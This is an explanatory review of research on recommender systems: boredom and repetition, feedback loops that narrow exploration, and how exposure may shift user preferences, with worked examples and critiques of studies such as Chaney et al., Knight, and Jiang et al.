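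Warlop and colleagues then used the data to build simulated users and compared greedy choice with the best long-run plan. Both used an exact model of how the simulated users would respond. In the MovieLens simulation, greedy choice averaged 3.536 and the best plan 3.555, only half a percent more. They also built a simulator from 15 days of clicks at the advertising company Criteo, which had shown each user two versions of its advertisements at varying frequencies. Compared with always showing the worse version, always showing the better one got 46% more clicks, greedy choice that took recent history into account got 61% more, and the best plan got 95% more.

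In the Criteo simulation, short-sightedness did more harm than ignoring recent history, the reverse of Ruth's six mornings. This result may overstate the benefit of planning, because the simulator estimated a separate click rate for each of the 1,024 possible recent histories, and the planner would treat any rates that came out too high by chance as real. Clicks on advertisements are also a poor measure of enjoyment. Even so, the two simulations suggest that the value of planning varies a great deal between settings, and that a platform would have to measure it for its own users.

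Another approach treats boredom as a state that people enter and leave. Kapoor (2014) developed such a model from Last.fm listening records in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, and a version appeared as *Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015). In the model, a listener is in one of two hidden states for each familiar song: "sensitisation", when they keep returning to the song after short gaps, or boredom, when the gaps are long. The model infers the current state from the gaps so far, and the chance of changing state depends on how long the listener has been in it.

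On average, only 23% of what people played in these records was new to them. A separate analysis in the thesis found that people tended to stay with an artist at first, and only later became increasingly likely to switch. After switching, they were at first quite likely to come back, then less likely, and then somewhat more likely again. The rebounding model leaves out the early stage, when people want more of the same, so a recommender built on it might stop recommending a song just as the listener was beginning to love it.

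Kapoor tested the two-state model by predicting which familiar songs people would play in later sessions. About 16% of the model's top ten suggestions matched what the listener later played, compared with 13% for the best rival method, which favoured recently played songs. The two methods did almost equally well on songs in the sensitised state. On songs that people returned to after a long gap, which made up roughly three-quarters of the familiar songs played, the two-state model was right about 5% of the time and its rival about 2%.

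This is useful evidence that the timing of repeats follows a pattern, but only indirect evidence about boredom. Someone may go a long time without playing a song because they are tired of it, have been on holiday, or play it only at parties. The test also compared predictions with what people chose for themselves, so it cannot show that they would have welcomed the same songs as recommendations.

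### The comics experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of order from the effect of people's own choices. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) paid online workers in the United States to read 50 comics and rate each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family strip, an office strip, a gag cartoon, a conservative political cartoon and a liberal one. Of the people who passed the attention checks, 40 had read the series in rotation and 38 had read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups read the same comics, in the same order within each series.

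Three of the five series received higher average ratings in rotation, though the averages should have matched if tastes were fixed. Ratings were higher by 0.57 points for the liberal cartoonist (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), 0.45 for the conservative cartoonist and 0.29 for the family strip. The differences for the other two series were small enough to be due to chance. Of the readers who saw the comics in rotation, 78% said the selection had captured their preferences, compared with 63% of the other readers.

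The effects are modest for such heavy repetition, and they may partly reflect tiredness with comics in general rather than with a particular series. The group that read in blocks saw all ten comics from the last series at the end of a session of up to half an hour, while the group that read in rotation saw the comics from that series spread over the whole session. The experiment also didn't test recovery, since nobody came back to a series after a long rest. The confidence intervals treat each person's ten ratings of a series as unrelated, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

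The benefit of variety may depend on how often people read comics. People who read them less than daily rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Enthusiasts may prefer to immerse themselves in one series at a time. But only 17 daily readers saw the rotation and 16 saw the blocks. If those 17 happened to rate more harshly, every series would have received lower ratings in rotation. Leqi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reader may tire at different rates, and leave the cause to later work.

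### A home robot that must repeat itself

Repetition is harder to avoid when there is little to choose from. ElliQ, a commercial robot that keeps older people company at home, can suggest about 150 activities, including games, conversations and health check-ins. Some of these are meant to be routine. If the person accepts an activity, the robot may propose another afterwards. The session ends at the first refusal. The company already had rules for each activity that stopped the robot from proposing it too often or too soon after the last time.

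*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) reports a trial with 34 of the robot's test users. A bandit algorithm learned which activities each person accepted and chose among those that the company's spacing rules allowed. People accepted 61% of its suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight. The company's older method, a set of hand-written rules with some randomness, had an acceptance rate of 64.7%.

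Zvi and Kaminka take these results as evidence that boredom is a key factor in whether people stay receptive. The trial does not isolate boredom, however, because the spacing rules applied to every group throughout, including under the older method. The rise from 61% to 68.9% may therefore come from the bandit learning what each person liked, and the bandit began below the older method. People may also have grown used to the robot over the eight weeks. To measure the effect of spacing, the company would need to switch the rules off for a random group of users. The trial still shows that a simple bandit can work within such rules and improve over time.

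A separate part of the paper replaces the company's common rules with a boredom threshold for each person and each activity. It assumes that a person always refuses an activity if it is recommended again before the threshold has passed. After that, the person accepts with a fixed probability that reflects how much they like the activity. One person might be happy to draw every day and another only twice a week.

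The algorithm searches for each threshold as one might guess a number between 1 and 14, by trying a gap and narrowing the range based on the response. It tries each gap several times, because people sometimes decline an activity even after a long enough break. Once it has found the threshold, it waits at least that long between suggestions of the activity and learns in the usual way how much the person likes it.

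Zvi and Kaminka tested this on 117 simulated users. The users' preferences for 42 activities came from real ElliQ data, but most of their boredom thresholds were drawn at random. With a minimum gap between repeats, the simulated users accepted an average of 4.58 activities per session, compared with 2.49 under a standard bandit that ignored boredom. With a cap on how often an activity could appear, they accepted an average of 7.08, compared with 5.22 under the standard bandit.

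These simulations show that the algorithm can find sharp thresholds if they exist, but not that people have them. A user whose interest returned gradually would give less clear responses, and the advantage might shrink. If people do have sharp thresholds, greedy choice is riskier, because a sudden recovery of interest breaks the condition that guarantees it half of the best total.

Learning was also slow. The faster version of the algorithm needed an average of 562 sessions to find the minimum gaps, and the results above count only the last 500 of 3,000 sessions, after the learning was over. Those 562 sessions would take about nine months at two a day, or about seven weeks at twelve a day, the rate implied by the paper's simulation of the company's own rules. In a test on one simulated user, starting with a rough idea of each threshold and changing the order of testing cut the learning period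 from 519 sessions to 299.

### Complaints about today's feeds

The theory is better developed than the evidence from large platforms. The Last.fm records end in 2009, the Criteo data cover advertisements, and none of these studies randomly varied repetition in a large social or video feed.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) provides more recent but less exact evidence from interviews with 12 users of content feeds, all of whom had noticed repetitive content. Some noticed it in almost every session and others a few times a week. Eight kept scrolling in the hope of finding something different, and six switched to another app. Three marked posts as "not interested", but one of these users said that more posts from the same category replaced them. Nine wanted something different but could not say what, so the search bar was of little use to them.

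Twelve interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, and not all the complaints describe boredom. One person felt stuck in a loop of food and skincare posts, which sounds like satiation and might pass after a break from both subjects. Another said that the algorithm "only knows one side of me". A break would not fix that, because the feed would still leave out this person's other interests when the old subjects returned.

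## How a system that learns from its own recommendations stops exploring

A feed can come to reflect only some of a person's interests because some of a recommender's mistakes last much longer than others. If Ruth's podcast app overestimates her interest in true crime, it recommends true crime, she skips it, and the app lowers its estimate. But if it underestimates her interest in history and stops recommending it, the app gets no new evidence to correct that estimate.

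Suppose the app tries two episodes on each of twenty subjects and drops any subject she skips both times. She would play 60% of the episodes on ten of these subjects and 20% on the other ten. On average, the app drops 1.6 of the subjects she likes and gets no further data to correct the mistake. It also keeps 3.6 of the subjects she doesn't like, but it can correct those errors when she skips later episodes. The remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates of her interest in subjects it no longer recommends.

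The data that do arrive can also mislead. Ruth may play an episode because it suits her or because it was at the top of her screen, and a model that doesn't account for the second reason will treat every play as evidence of her taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding. They simulated a system that keeps retraining on such data.

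### A hundred simulated users

The simulated platform has 100 users. Ten new items arrive at each step, so there are 1,000 by the end of a 100-step run. Each item $i$ has a value to each user $u$, between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout:

$$V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}$$

Here $P$ is the part of the value that the user can judge in advance, and $Q$ is the part that the user cannot. On average $P$ makes up 98% of the total, so these users are very good judges of what they will like. But they pay much more attention to the top of a list than to the rest of it. At each step, a user picks the item with the highest value of

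$$n^{-0.8} \, P_{ui}$$

where $n$ is the item's position in the list. An item in fifth place has to look 3.6 times as good as the item in first place to win. If Ruth's app put a gardening episode worth 0.3 to her in first place and a history episode worth 0.9 in fifth, she would play the gardening episode, since 0.9 × 0.276 is only about 0.25. The app would then record a play for gardening.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common ways of ranking items: by overall popularity, by the match between an item's attributes and the user's record (content filtering), by what the user's contacts did (social filtering), and by matrix factorisation. As benchmarks, they added a random ranking and an "ideal" one that used the true values. Under all six, the platform mixed new items into each user's list to represent items people find without the recommender. Values were fixed and no user could choose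 the same item twice, so neither boredom nor a change in taste could affect the results.

In one version, users saw only new items for 50 steps. The system then trained once on their choices and made recommendations for another 50 steps without retraining. In the other, the system began recommending after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the choices so far, including those its own rankings had influenced.

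The researchers measured homogenisation by matching each user with the one the system rated most similar and calculating the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. If Ruth and her match have each played ten episodes and four are the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. If six are the same, it is 6/14, or 0.43. People with similar tastes ought to overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the index the same pairs would have had under the ideal ranking.

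When the system trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the system kept retraining, all four common methods pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in value to users. The random ranking had no such effect. Pairing users at random instead of by similarity gave the same general result, with popularity ranking raising the overlap most and content filtering least.

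However, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. The system that kept retraining also began with a fifth as much data from the period before recommendations, and it then influenced users for almost twice as long.

The title's claim that confounding "decreases utility" is also stronger than the evidence. The claim rests partly on the finding that users who did worse relative to the ideal ranking tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, but the overlap need not have caused the loss. A model will fit someone with unusual tastes badly and recommend other people's favourites, which would increase the overlap and lower the value that person gets.

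Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining leads users to consume a narrower range of items, but the Jaccard index compares people with one another. Two people can share more episodes while each hears a wider range of subjects, so greater overlap does not mean that each person is in a filter bubble.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description rather than the original code, and ran it 400 times for each method instead of ten. Their figures did not match exactly, but homogenisation was again much greater with repeated training. This makes it unlikely that a programming error or a few odd runs produced the original result. The new version kept the same assumptions about users, so it is not evidence that real people choose as the simulated users do.

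Confounding also makes it harder to tell which recommender is best. Researchers often test a new system on old records by checking whether it predicts what people chose. The MovieLens ratings, for example, come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so Chaney and colleagues expect them to favour other systems of that kind. A system that recommended an excellent film the site had never suggested would gain little in the test, because few people would have rated the film.

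One way to correct for this is to give more weight to choices the old system made unlikely. If history had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing on Ruth's screen, each play of a history episode would count as twenty. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise the value users received and reduce homogenisation. But weighting can't help with a subject that had no chance of appearing, because there are no plays to multiply, so the system has to show some of everything first.

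### Mistaking familiarity for quality

Tastes never change in that simulation, so the system only has to measure them. Its task is harder if recommendations also affect how much people enjoy things. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, describes a model of this case in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. The full model appears in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (2026). The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that experience of a good can increase later enjoyment of it. Knight adds that too much experience reduces enjoyment, so enjoyment follows an inverted U as familiarity grows.

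There is some evidence of this shape for individual songs. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) analysed streaming data and found that the chance of someone listening to a song rose with the number of exposures, peaked at about 12 and then fell. The figure of 12 is approximate because it comes from fitting a symmetrical curve to asymmetrical data. Someone might reach 12 exposures to a song within a month, whereas Knight is mainly interested in whole styles of music, which people may take years to appreciate or tire of. The song data do not show that the same curve applies over such long periods.

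A much simpler model than Knight's, with invented numbers, is enough to explain the argument. Suppose Ruth's app features one genre each month. Her familiarity with a genre, $k$, rises by 1 in a month when the app features it and falls by 1 in a month when it does not, but never goes below 0 or above 6. Her enjoyment is $4 + k(6-k)$ for comedy and $1 + k(6-k)$ for jazz:

| Familiarity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
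|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 4 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Jazz | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Ruth starts with a familiarity of 3 for comedy and 0 for jazz. If the app features comedy every month, her monthly enjoyment falls from 13 to 12, 9 and then 4, where it stays. If the app then featured jazz for three months, she would get 1, 6 and 9 from it, and her enjoyment of comedy would recover. Alternating between the two would then give her 13 and 9 in turn, an average of 11 a month.

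Knight considers two kinds of curator (a person or algorithm that chooses what the audience gets), and both can fail to make this change. One kind treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. For Ruth, it would rate comedy 4, and jazz 1 after trying it for a single month. It would then keep choosing comedy and correctly predict an enjoyment of 4 each month.

Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator's beliefs fit all the data its choices produce but are wrong about what would happen if it chose differently. More data of the same kind cannot correct them. The app would score perfectly on standard measures of accuracy, although Ruth is getting about a third of the enjoyment she could have.

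Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the rate at which this curator explores in Knight's model eventually falls to zero. The curator therefore stops testing unfamiliar items before anyone has had time to learn to like them. Exploring less over time would make sense if quality really were fixed, because each further test would teach the curator less.

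The curator may also alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a poor one, which Knight calls "straddling". In a different example, suppose comedy is worth 5 points an episode to Ruth when it fills her whole feed, and 1 point more for each tenth of the feed that goes to something else. A mediocre quiz show is always worth 6. When comedy takes up nine-tenths of the feed, it is also worth 6, so the app rates the two shows equally. If the app showed more comedy, comedy's rating would fall below the quiz's and the app would shift towards the quiz; if it showed less, comedy's rating would rise and the app would shift back. The app therefore settles at nine-tenths comedy, where Ruth gets 6 points an episode. An even split would give her 10 points for each comedy episode and 6 for each quiz episode, an average of 8.

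### Understanding familiarity but stopping the test too soon

The other curator in Knight's model accounts for the effect of familiarity but plans over too short a period. Ruth's app might have the whole table of her enjoyment and still choose comedy every month if it looked only one month ahead, because comedy would score 4 that month and the alternative would score 1.

Platforms have the same problem when they use experiments to decide what to show. Suppose the app moved a random group of listeners like Ruth, all tired of comedy and new to jazz, over to jazz. After one month, each listener in the jazz group would have 1 point and each in the comedy group 4. After two months the totals would be 7 and 8, and the company might well abandon the idea. After three months they would be 16 and 12. Knight argues that the problem is much worse in real tests, which usually run for weeks or months,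 while tastes in music develop over years or decades.

A longer test would not be enough for a curator that treated the results as fixed qualities of jazz and comedy, because it might conclude that jazz was better and then overplay it. A curator that already understood the effect of familiarity would only need to look further ahead.

Knight's best-known example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and which many people at first dismissed as a fad. Knight imagines that in 1978 an algorithm controlled all discovery of new music and tested hip-hop on people used to disco and funk. They would have shown little interest, and the algorithm would have stopped promoting it before they could learn to enjoy it.

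This is a thought experiment, and the real history supports only part of it. Hip-hop took about two decades to become the best-selling music in the United States, which fits the idea that tastes form slowly. But the people who ran radio stations also largely avoided it for years, so reluctance to promote unfamiliar music is not unique to algorithms. Hip-hop survived because listeners could find it elsewhere. Listeners can still find music through friends, films and live events, so the danger Knight describes depends on how far recommenders have replaced these routes.

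### Why some mistakes help

Prediction errors may help when accurate predictions keep a curator recommending the same items. Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials and found that moderate prediction error could raise people's long-run enjoyment, while large error lowered it. Errors reduced the repetition of overplayed favourites and exposed people repeatedly to unfamiliar items. The benefit was clearer with three or more items, where an accurate system could show an excellent new item too rarely for people to develop a taste for it.

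The benefit of rest alone can be seen in the feed where Ruth's comedy is worth 5 points when it fills the feed and a point more for each tenth that goes elsewhere. Leave out the quiz, and suppose the app sometimes plays a random episode by mistake, worth 2 points on average. Her average enjoyment then depends on how often it does so:

| Share of episodes played by mistake | 0% | 10% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
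|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average enjoyment per episode | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Ruth always enjoys the random episodes less than the comedy they replace, but a few of them raise her average enjoyment because they make the remaining comedy fresher. Once more than 35% of the episodes are random, each additional one lowers that average.

Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that a company could get this benefit by adding variety deliberately instead of making its predictions worse, and that choosing the variety could avoid most of the bad episodes. Complete randomness would probably do harm. Schnidman (2026) used an economic model of the recorded music industry to estimate that random recommendations on Spotify would reduce consumers' welfare by about 2%, because fewer songs would enter the market. Recommending the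 most popular songs, regardless of individual taste, would reduce it by about 5%.

### Whether real platforms stop exploring

Engineers can fairly reply that large platforms do not behave like the worst case in these models, because new items arrive constantly and many companies explore on purpose. Spotify's Mounia Lalmas has spoken publicly about the need to balance familiar songs with new ones, according to *The art and science of recommender systems*. In 2026 Spotify reported that a new podcast recommender, GLIDE, had increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in online tests. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a large video platform that now uses a recommender designed to arouse curiosity. Exploration is therefore unlikely to have fallen to zero at these companies. Knight says that Spotify has become more conservative in recent years, but the model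 cannot establish this because it contains no data from any platform.

New items alone do not break the feedback loop. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, ten new items arrived at every step and the platform mixed them into everyone's lists, yet homogenisation still increased.

Deliberate exploration is a better answer, but how much it helps depends on why the system has underrated an item. Ruth skipped two history episodes by bad luck, so a few more trials would probably correct the app's estimate. But if the app tried jazz for a single month every so often, her familiarity would return to zero each time and every trial would give a score of 1. That score would accurately measure her reaction to music she has not yet learned to enjoy, so a platform could explore constantly in this way and still reject everything that takes time to like.

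Nobody knows how much of a typical catalogue is like jazz in this example. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports that users in all its experimental groups were more likely to click on articles that repeated what they had already seen and covered a narrower range. Unfamiliar material may therefore start at a disadvantage in any test based on clicks. But the result does not show whether readers were right to pass over the unfamiliar articles or would have come to like them after seeing more.

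Knight's model predicts that systems optimising for short-term engagement will give narrower recommendations than human editors do, and that people will tire of them sooner. Knight proposes testing this by comparing algorithmic playlists with those that people compile. Listeners who seek out an editor's playlist may already be more adventurous, so a fair test would have to assign playlists at random. It would also have to run for years to follow listeners' taste for a whole genre from first hearing to fatigue, and few companies would keep some of their customers on a possibly worse service for that long.

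## How exposure can change a user's interests

Preference shift is a change in what a user likes caused by what the system showed them. One account of it is Knight's model, in which enjoyment rises with familiarity and later falls. Another family of models assumes that interest is self-reinforcing.

### Interest that reinforces itself

The best-known of these models comes from researchers at DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They write $\mu_t(a)$ for a user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. Interest can be any number, positive or negative. In their simulation, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which is 50% when interest is zero. Interest then changes by a fixed amount $\delta(a)$:

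$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{after no click} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Ruth's podcast app recommends episodes on a subject for which $\delta$ is 0.1:

| Ruth's interest | Chance that she plays the episode | Average change in interest |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −0.076 |
| −0.5 | 38% | −0.024 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | +0.024 |
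| 2 | 88% | +0.076 |

The further her interest in a subject is from zero, the harder each recommendation pushes it in the same direction, so early luck can determine whether she ends up liking or disliking the subject. If her interest starts at 0.5 and the app keeps recommending the subject, there is a 94% chance that her interest will climb without limit and a 6% chance that a run of early skips will turn her against the subject permanently.

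Jiang and colleagues call such runaway change degeneracy. They measure the total distance between a user's current and original interests, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually passes every limit, even if it later shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if it passes every limit and stays beyond it. With probability 1,

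$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty, \qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

They then prove when each kind occurs for an item that the system keeps showing. Let $\Delta$ be the change in interest after one showing. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold $\mu_\circ$ such that interest at or above it has some chance of rising and interest at or below it has some chance of falling:

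$$P(\Delta > 0 \mid \mu) > 0 \ \text{ for } \mu \ge \mu_\circ, \qquad P(\Delta < 0 \mid \mu) > 0 \ \text{ for } \mu \le \mu_\circ$$

Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single change exceeds some fixed size and there is a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \mu] > \varepsilon \ \text{ for all high enough } \mu, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \mu] < -\varepsilon \ \text{ for all low enough } \mu$$

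Jiang and colleagues describe these conditions as very mild. The first set is mild, but weak degeneracy may mean little in practice. Suppose each play lowered Ruth's interest by 0.01 and each skip raised it by 0.01. Her interest would stay within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time, yet it would count as weakly degenerate because, given unlimited time, an extremely long run of skips will happen. The second set is not mild, because it assumes that strong interests keep growing and strong dislikes keep deepening. The theorem therefore describes what happens if interests reinforce themselves, but it is not evidence that they do. In a simpler version in the paper's appendix, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, interest generally diverges if $k$ is positive but settles at $-b/k$ if $k$ is between −2 and 0.

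### What the recommender adds

Jiang and colleagues study the echo chamber separately from the filter bubble by imagining a system that shows one item over and over. Because the system makes no choices, any change in interest comes from how the user reacts to exposure. The filter bubble is the system's part of the feedback loop, in which its selection of items determines which interests can change without limit, and how fast.

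Their simulation puts the halves together. One user faces 100 items, and the system shows five at each of 5,000 steps. Initial interests lie between −1 and 1, and each item's $\delta$ between −0.01 and 0.01. The researchers compared five algorithms by how fast the user's interests moved from where they began:

| Algorithm | How it picks the five items | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Highest $\delta$, whatever the current interest | Fastest |
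| Oracle | Highest current interest, which it knows exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and takes the highest | Third |
| UCB | Highest estimated click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth |
| Random | Ignores interest | Slowest |

Under every algorithm except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to about five. However, under the update rule as printed, a click lowers interest in any item with a negative $\delta$, which is roughly half of them. Interest in those items should stay near zero, contrary to the paper's claim that interest in every item runs to an extreme.

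The Oracle is a greedy recommender with perfectly accurate estimates of the user's interests, and this accuracy makes those interests diverge quickly. It always shows the five items the user likes most, the user probably clicks on them, and the clicks raise the interests that put those items on top. Surprisingly, adding a little random error to its estimates made interests diverge even faster. The five items the user likes most at the start are usually not those for which interest can grow fastest, and an occasional mistake lets one of the faster-growing interests reach the top. Larger errors slowed the divergence.

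Random choice spreads exposure across all 100 items, so each appears at one step in 20 on average, whereas a greedy system may show the same five at every step. If every interest moved equally fast per showing, the total distance would grow about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) as fast under the greedy system. Random choice doesn't stop the drift, though, because it still shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, and the count keeps rising for as long as the user stays.

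To stop the drift, a system would have to limit how often it shows any item. After $t$ steps the system has filled $5t$ places. If the number of available items grows more slowly than $t$, the average number of showings per item rises without limit, so no cap can hold. If five new items arrive at every step, the system can show each just once. The pool must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, but this is not enough, because a system can ignore the new items. Both Oracles did so in the simulation, and interests kept drifting. Thompson sampling needed proportional growth to stop the drift. Random choice and UCB seemed to stop it even with slower growth, but that run lasted only 10,000 steps, and by the same counting argument the drift would eventually resume.

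The remedy also works better for items than for categories. Ruth's app may add thousands of episodes a day, so it never has to repeat one, but it rarely adds a new subject. If listening to true crime increases her interest in the whole subject, new true-crime episodes will not help.

### Amplification and the Facebook test

In the simulation, the recommender can't use a user's liking for one item to predict whether they will like similar items, as most real recommenders do. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study the feedback loop between recommendations and interests in a system that uses matrix factorisation. They use "preference amplification" to mean the narrowing of a user's interests towards what the system recommends. The system gives each item a score $s$, which is positive if it expects the user to like the item, and predicts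 a click with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users lean slightly further than the system predicts, in the direction they already lean. The difference is greatest for moderate likes and dislikes and shrinks when opinions are firm. Suppose Ruth, a podcast listener, is moderately impressionable. If an app predicts that she will play 62% of the episodes on a subject, she plays 79%. The app raises its prediction to, say, 73%, and she plays 85%. They prove that if the items are varied enough, the system's estimate of the user's preferences grows more extreme at every step and never settles. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of a click drifted towards 1 for liked items and towards 0 for the rest. In another simulation, users began with a leaning towards problematic content. Even when that content made up only 0.1%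 of the catalogue, the system found it for them through ordinary items that resembled it.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that people's tastes always move past the system's prediction, which means the prediction can never match them. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, also object that the model has the system's estimate directly change the person's taste. A mistaken estimate would therefore change what Ruth likes before the app had shown her anything.

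Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. Facebook's rules allowed videos with borderline nudity, and the experiment selected users for whom these videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook cut the scores of these videos to a tenth, and a similar number of users served as a comparison group. The first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

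Engagement rose when the videos became scarce, which is good evidence that the feed had been showing these users too many of them. The experiment did not measure users' tastes, so the rise is not evidence that the feed had changed those tastes. If months of exposure had made users want the videos more and more, one might expect engagement to fall then. The rise fits at least as well with users having had enough of the videos, or never having wanted so many.

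### Information cocoons over a year

Jinghua Piao and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in large records of real behaviour from a video platform and from Microsoft News. Their 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* measures variety by information entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a person's content in category $i$. If Ruth divides her listening equally among four subjects, her entropy is 2 bits. If one subject takes 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits. After a year, more than 57% of active users had lower entropy than at the start, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*.

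This figure counts falls of any size, although the university presents it as a sign of how severe information cocoons are. If everyone's entropy varied at random, about half would have lower entropy after a year, and 57% is only modestly higher. People may also sample widely when they first join a service and then settle on what suits them, and a count of falls cannot separate that from the algorithm's effect.

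Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* models the feedback loop between users and recommendations. In the model, a population can be in one of three states: diversification, partial cocoons or deep cocoons. Matching new items to past ones pushes users towards cocoons, and learning from positive feedback strengthens this effect. Negative feedback and random exploration counteract it. A thumbs-down is therefore valuable because it provides negative feedback that a record of clicks lacks.

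In *Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate "selection cocoons", which users make by their own choices, from "recommendation cocoons", which the platform's algorithms make. Of 118,386 new users, 55.7% fell into a cocoon within a year, and their own choices played the larger part. Less active users were among the most susceptible, which would be surprising if cocoons came mainly from heavy exposure. However, the two causes are hard to separate over time, because a user's choices this month may reflect what the feed showed last month.

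### Growing keener or growing bored

The reinforcement models seem to contradict the evidence on boredom. When Ruth plays an episode by her favourite comedian, her interest in the next one rises in the reinforcement models but falls in the satiation models.

Psychologists have found that exposure to something can make people like it more or less. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like something simply because they have encountered it before. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of invented products, in which each further exposure raised ratings of attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other experiments they cite, people rated their happiness with a song 15 points lower, out of 100, after a minute than after ten seconds, and their happiness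 with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

Timescale can explain much of the conflict. Satiation comes and goes quickly, whereas a taste may form slowly and last. Both can happen to one person at once, if enjoyment is a slowly changing taste $b_t$ minus temporary satiation $s_t$:

$$r_t = b_t - \lambda s_t$$

Suppose Ruth's taste for the comedian starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with every play, while her satiation follows the rebounding model, with $\lambda = 4$ and half of it carrying over each day. After ten daily episodes, her taste has risen to 11, but her enjoyment of the eleventh would be only 7. If the app then left the comedian out for a week, her enjoyment of the next episode would be almost 11, more than for the first. Researchers who measured her enjoyment on the eleventh day would therefore conclude that she was bored, even though a measurement after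 the week's break would show that her taste had grown.

The two effects may also work at different levels. The satiation model tracked single items, whereas worries about reinforcement usually concern whole subjects or points of view. Ruth could be tired of one comedian but keener than ever on comedy. Exposure may affect beliefs differently again, since someone can tire of articles against rent control without becoming less opposed to it.

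*Discovery Dynamics* did not find the same rise and fall for classic rock albums at least 25 years old as it did for new songs. The chance that people would listen to the older albums only fell with repetition, presumably because they already knew the songs. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), a later study by the same team at the streaming service Deezer, grouped pairs of listeners and new songs by how often the song came up. At the first exposure, people played about 62% of songs nearly to the end, regardless of how often the songs came up later. That share rose and then fell for songs that came up 17 times or more, but fell from the start for those that came up 5 to 16 times. The grouping itself partly produces this pattern, because people rarely return dozens of times to a song that never grew on them.

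Research on sound in general is less consistent. *Discovery Dynamics* cites a meta-analysis in which liking for sounds first fell with repeated exposure and then rose. It also cites a review in which 50 of 57 studies of music were compatible with the opposite pattern, a rise followed by a fall, or with only the rise or only the fall.

Sguerra and colleagues also note that someone who discovers the Rolling Stones need not stop liking the Beatles. Many models can't represent this because they treat taste as a single position, so moving towards one kind of item means moving away from others. In their own model, repeating a song brings the listener closer to it without changing their distance from any other song. In that case, a new interest narrows a person's listening only if it takes time from the old ones or the system stops recommending the old ones.

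Reinforcement does not have to push interests to an extreme either. In the mere-exposure model that Curmei and colleagues propose, each exposure moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, so it never goes past the item. They find it implausible that interest can grow without limit, as it can in Jiang's model. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a scale with limits, where a degenerate interest gradually moves towards one end. The prediction still looks too strong, because an interest of 5 already implies that the user clicks 99.3% of the time.

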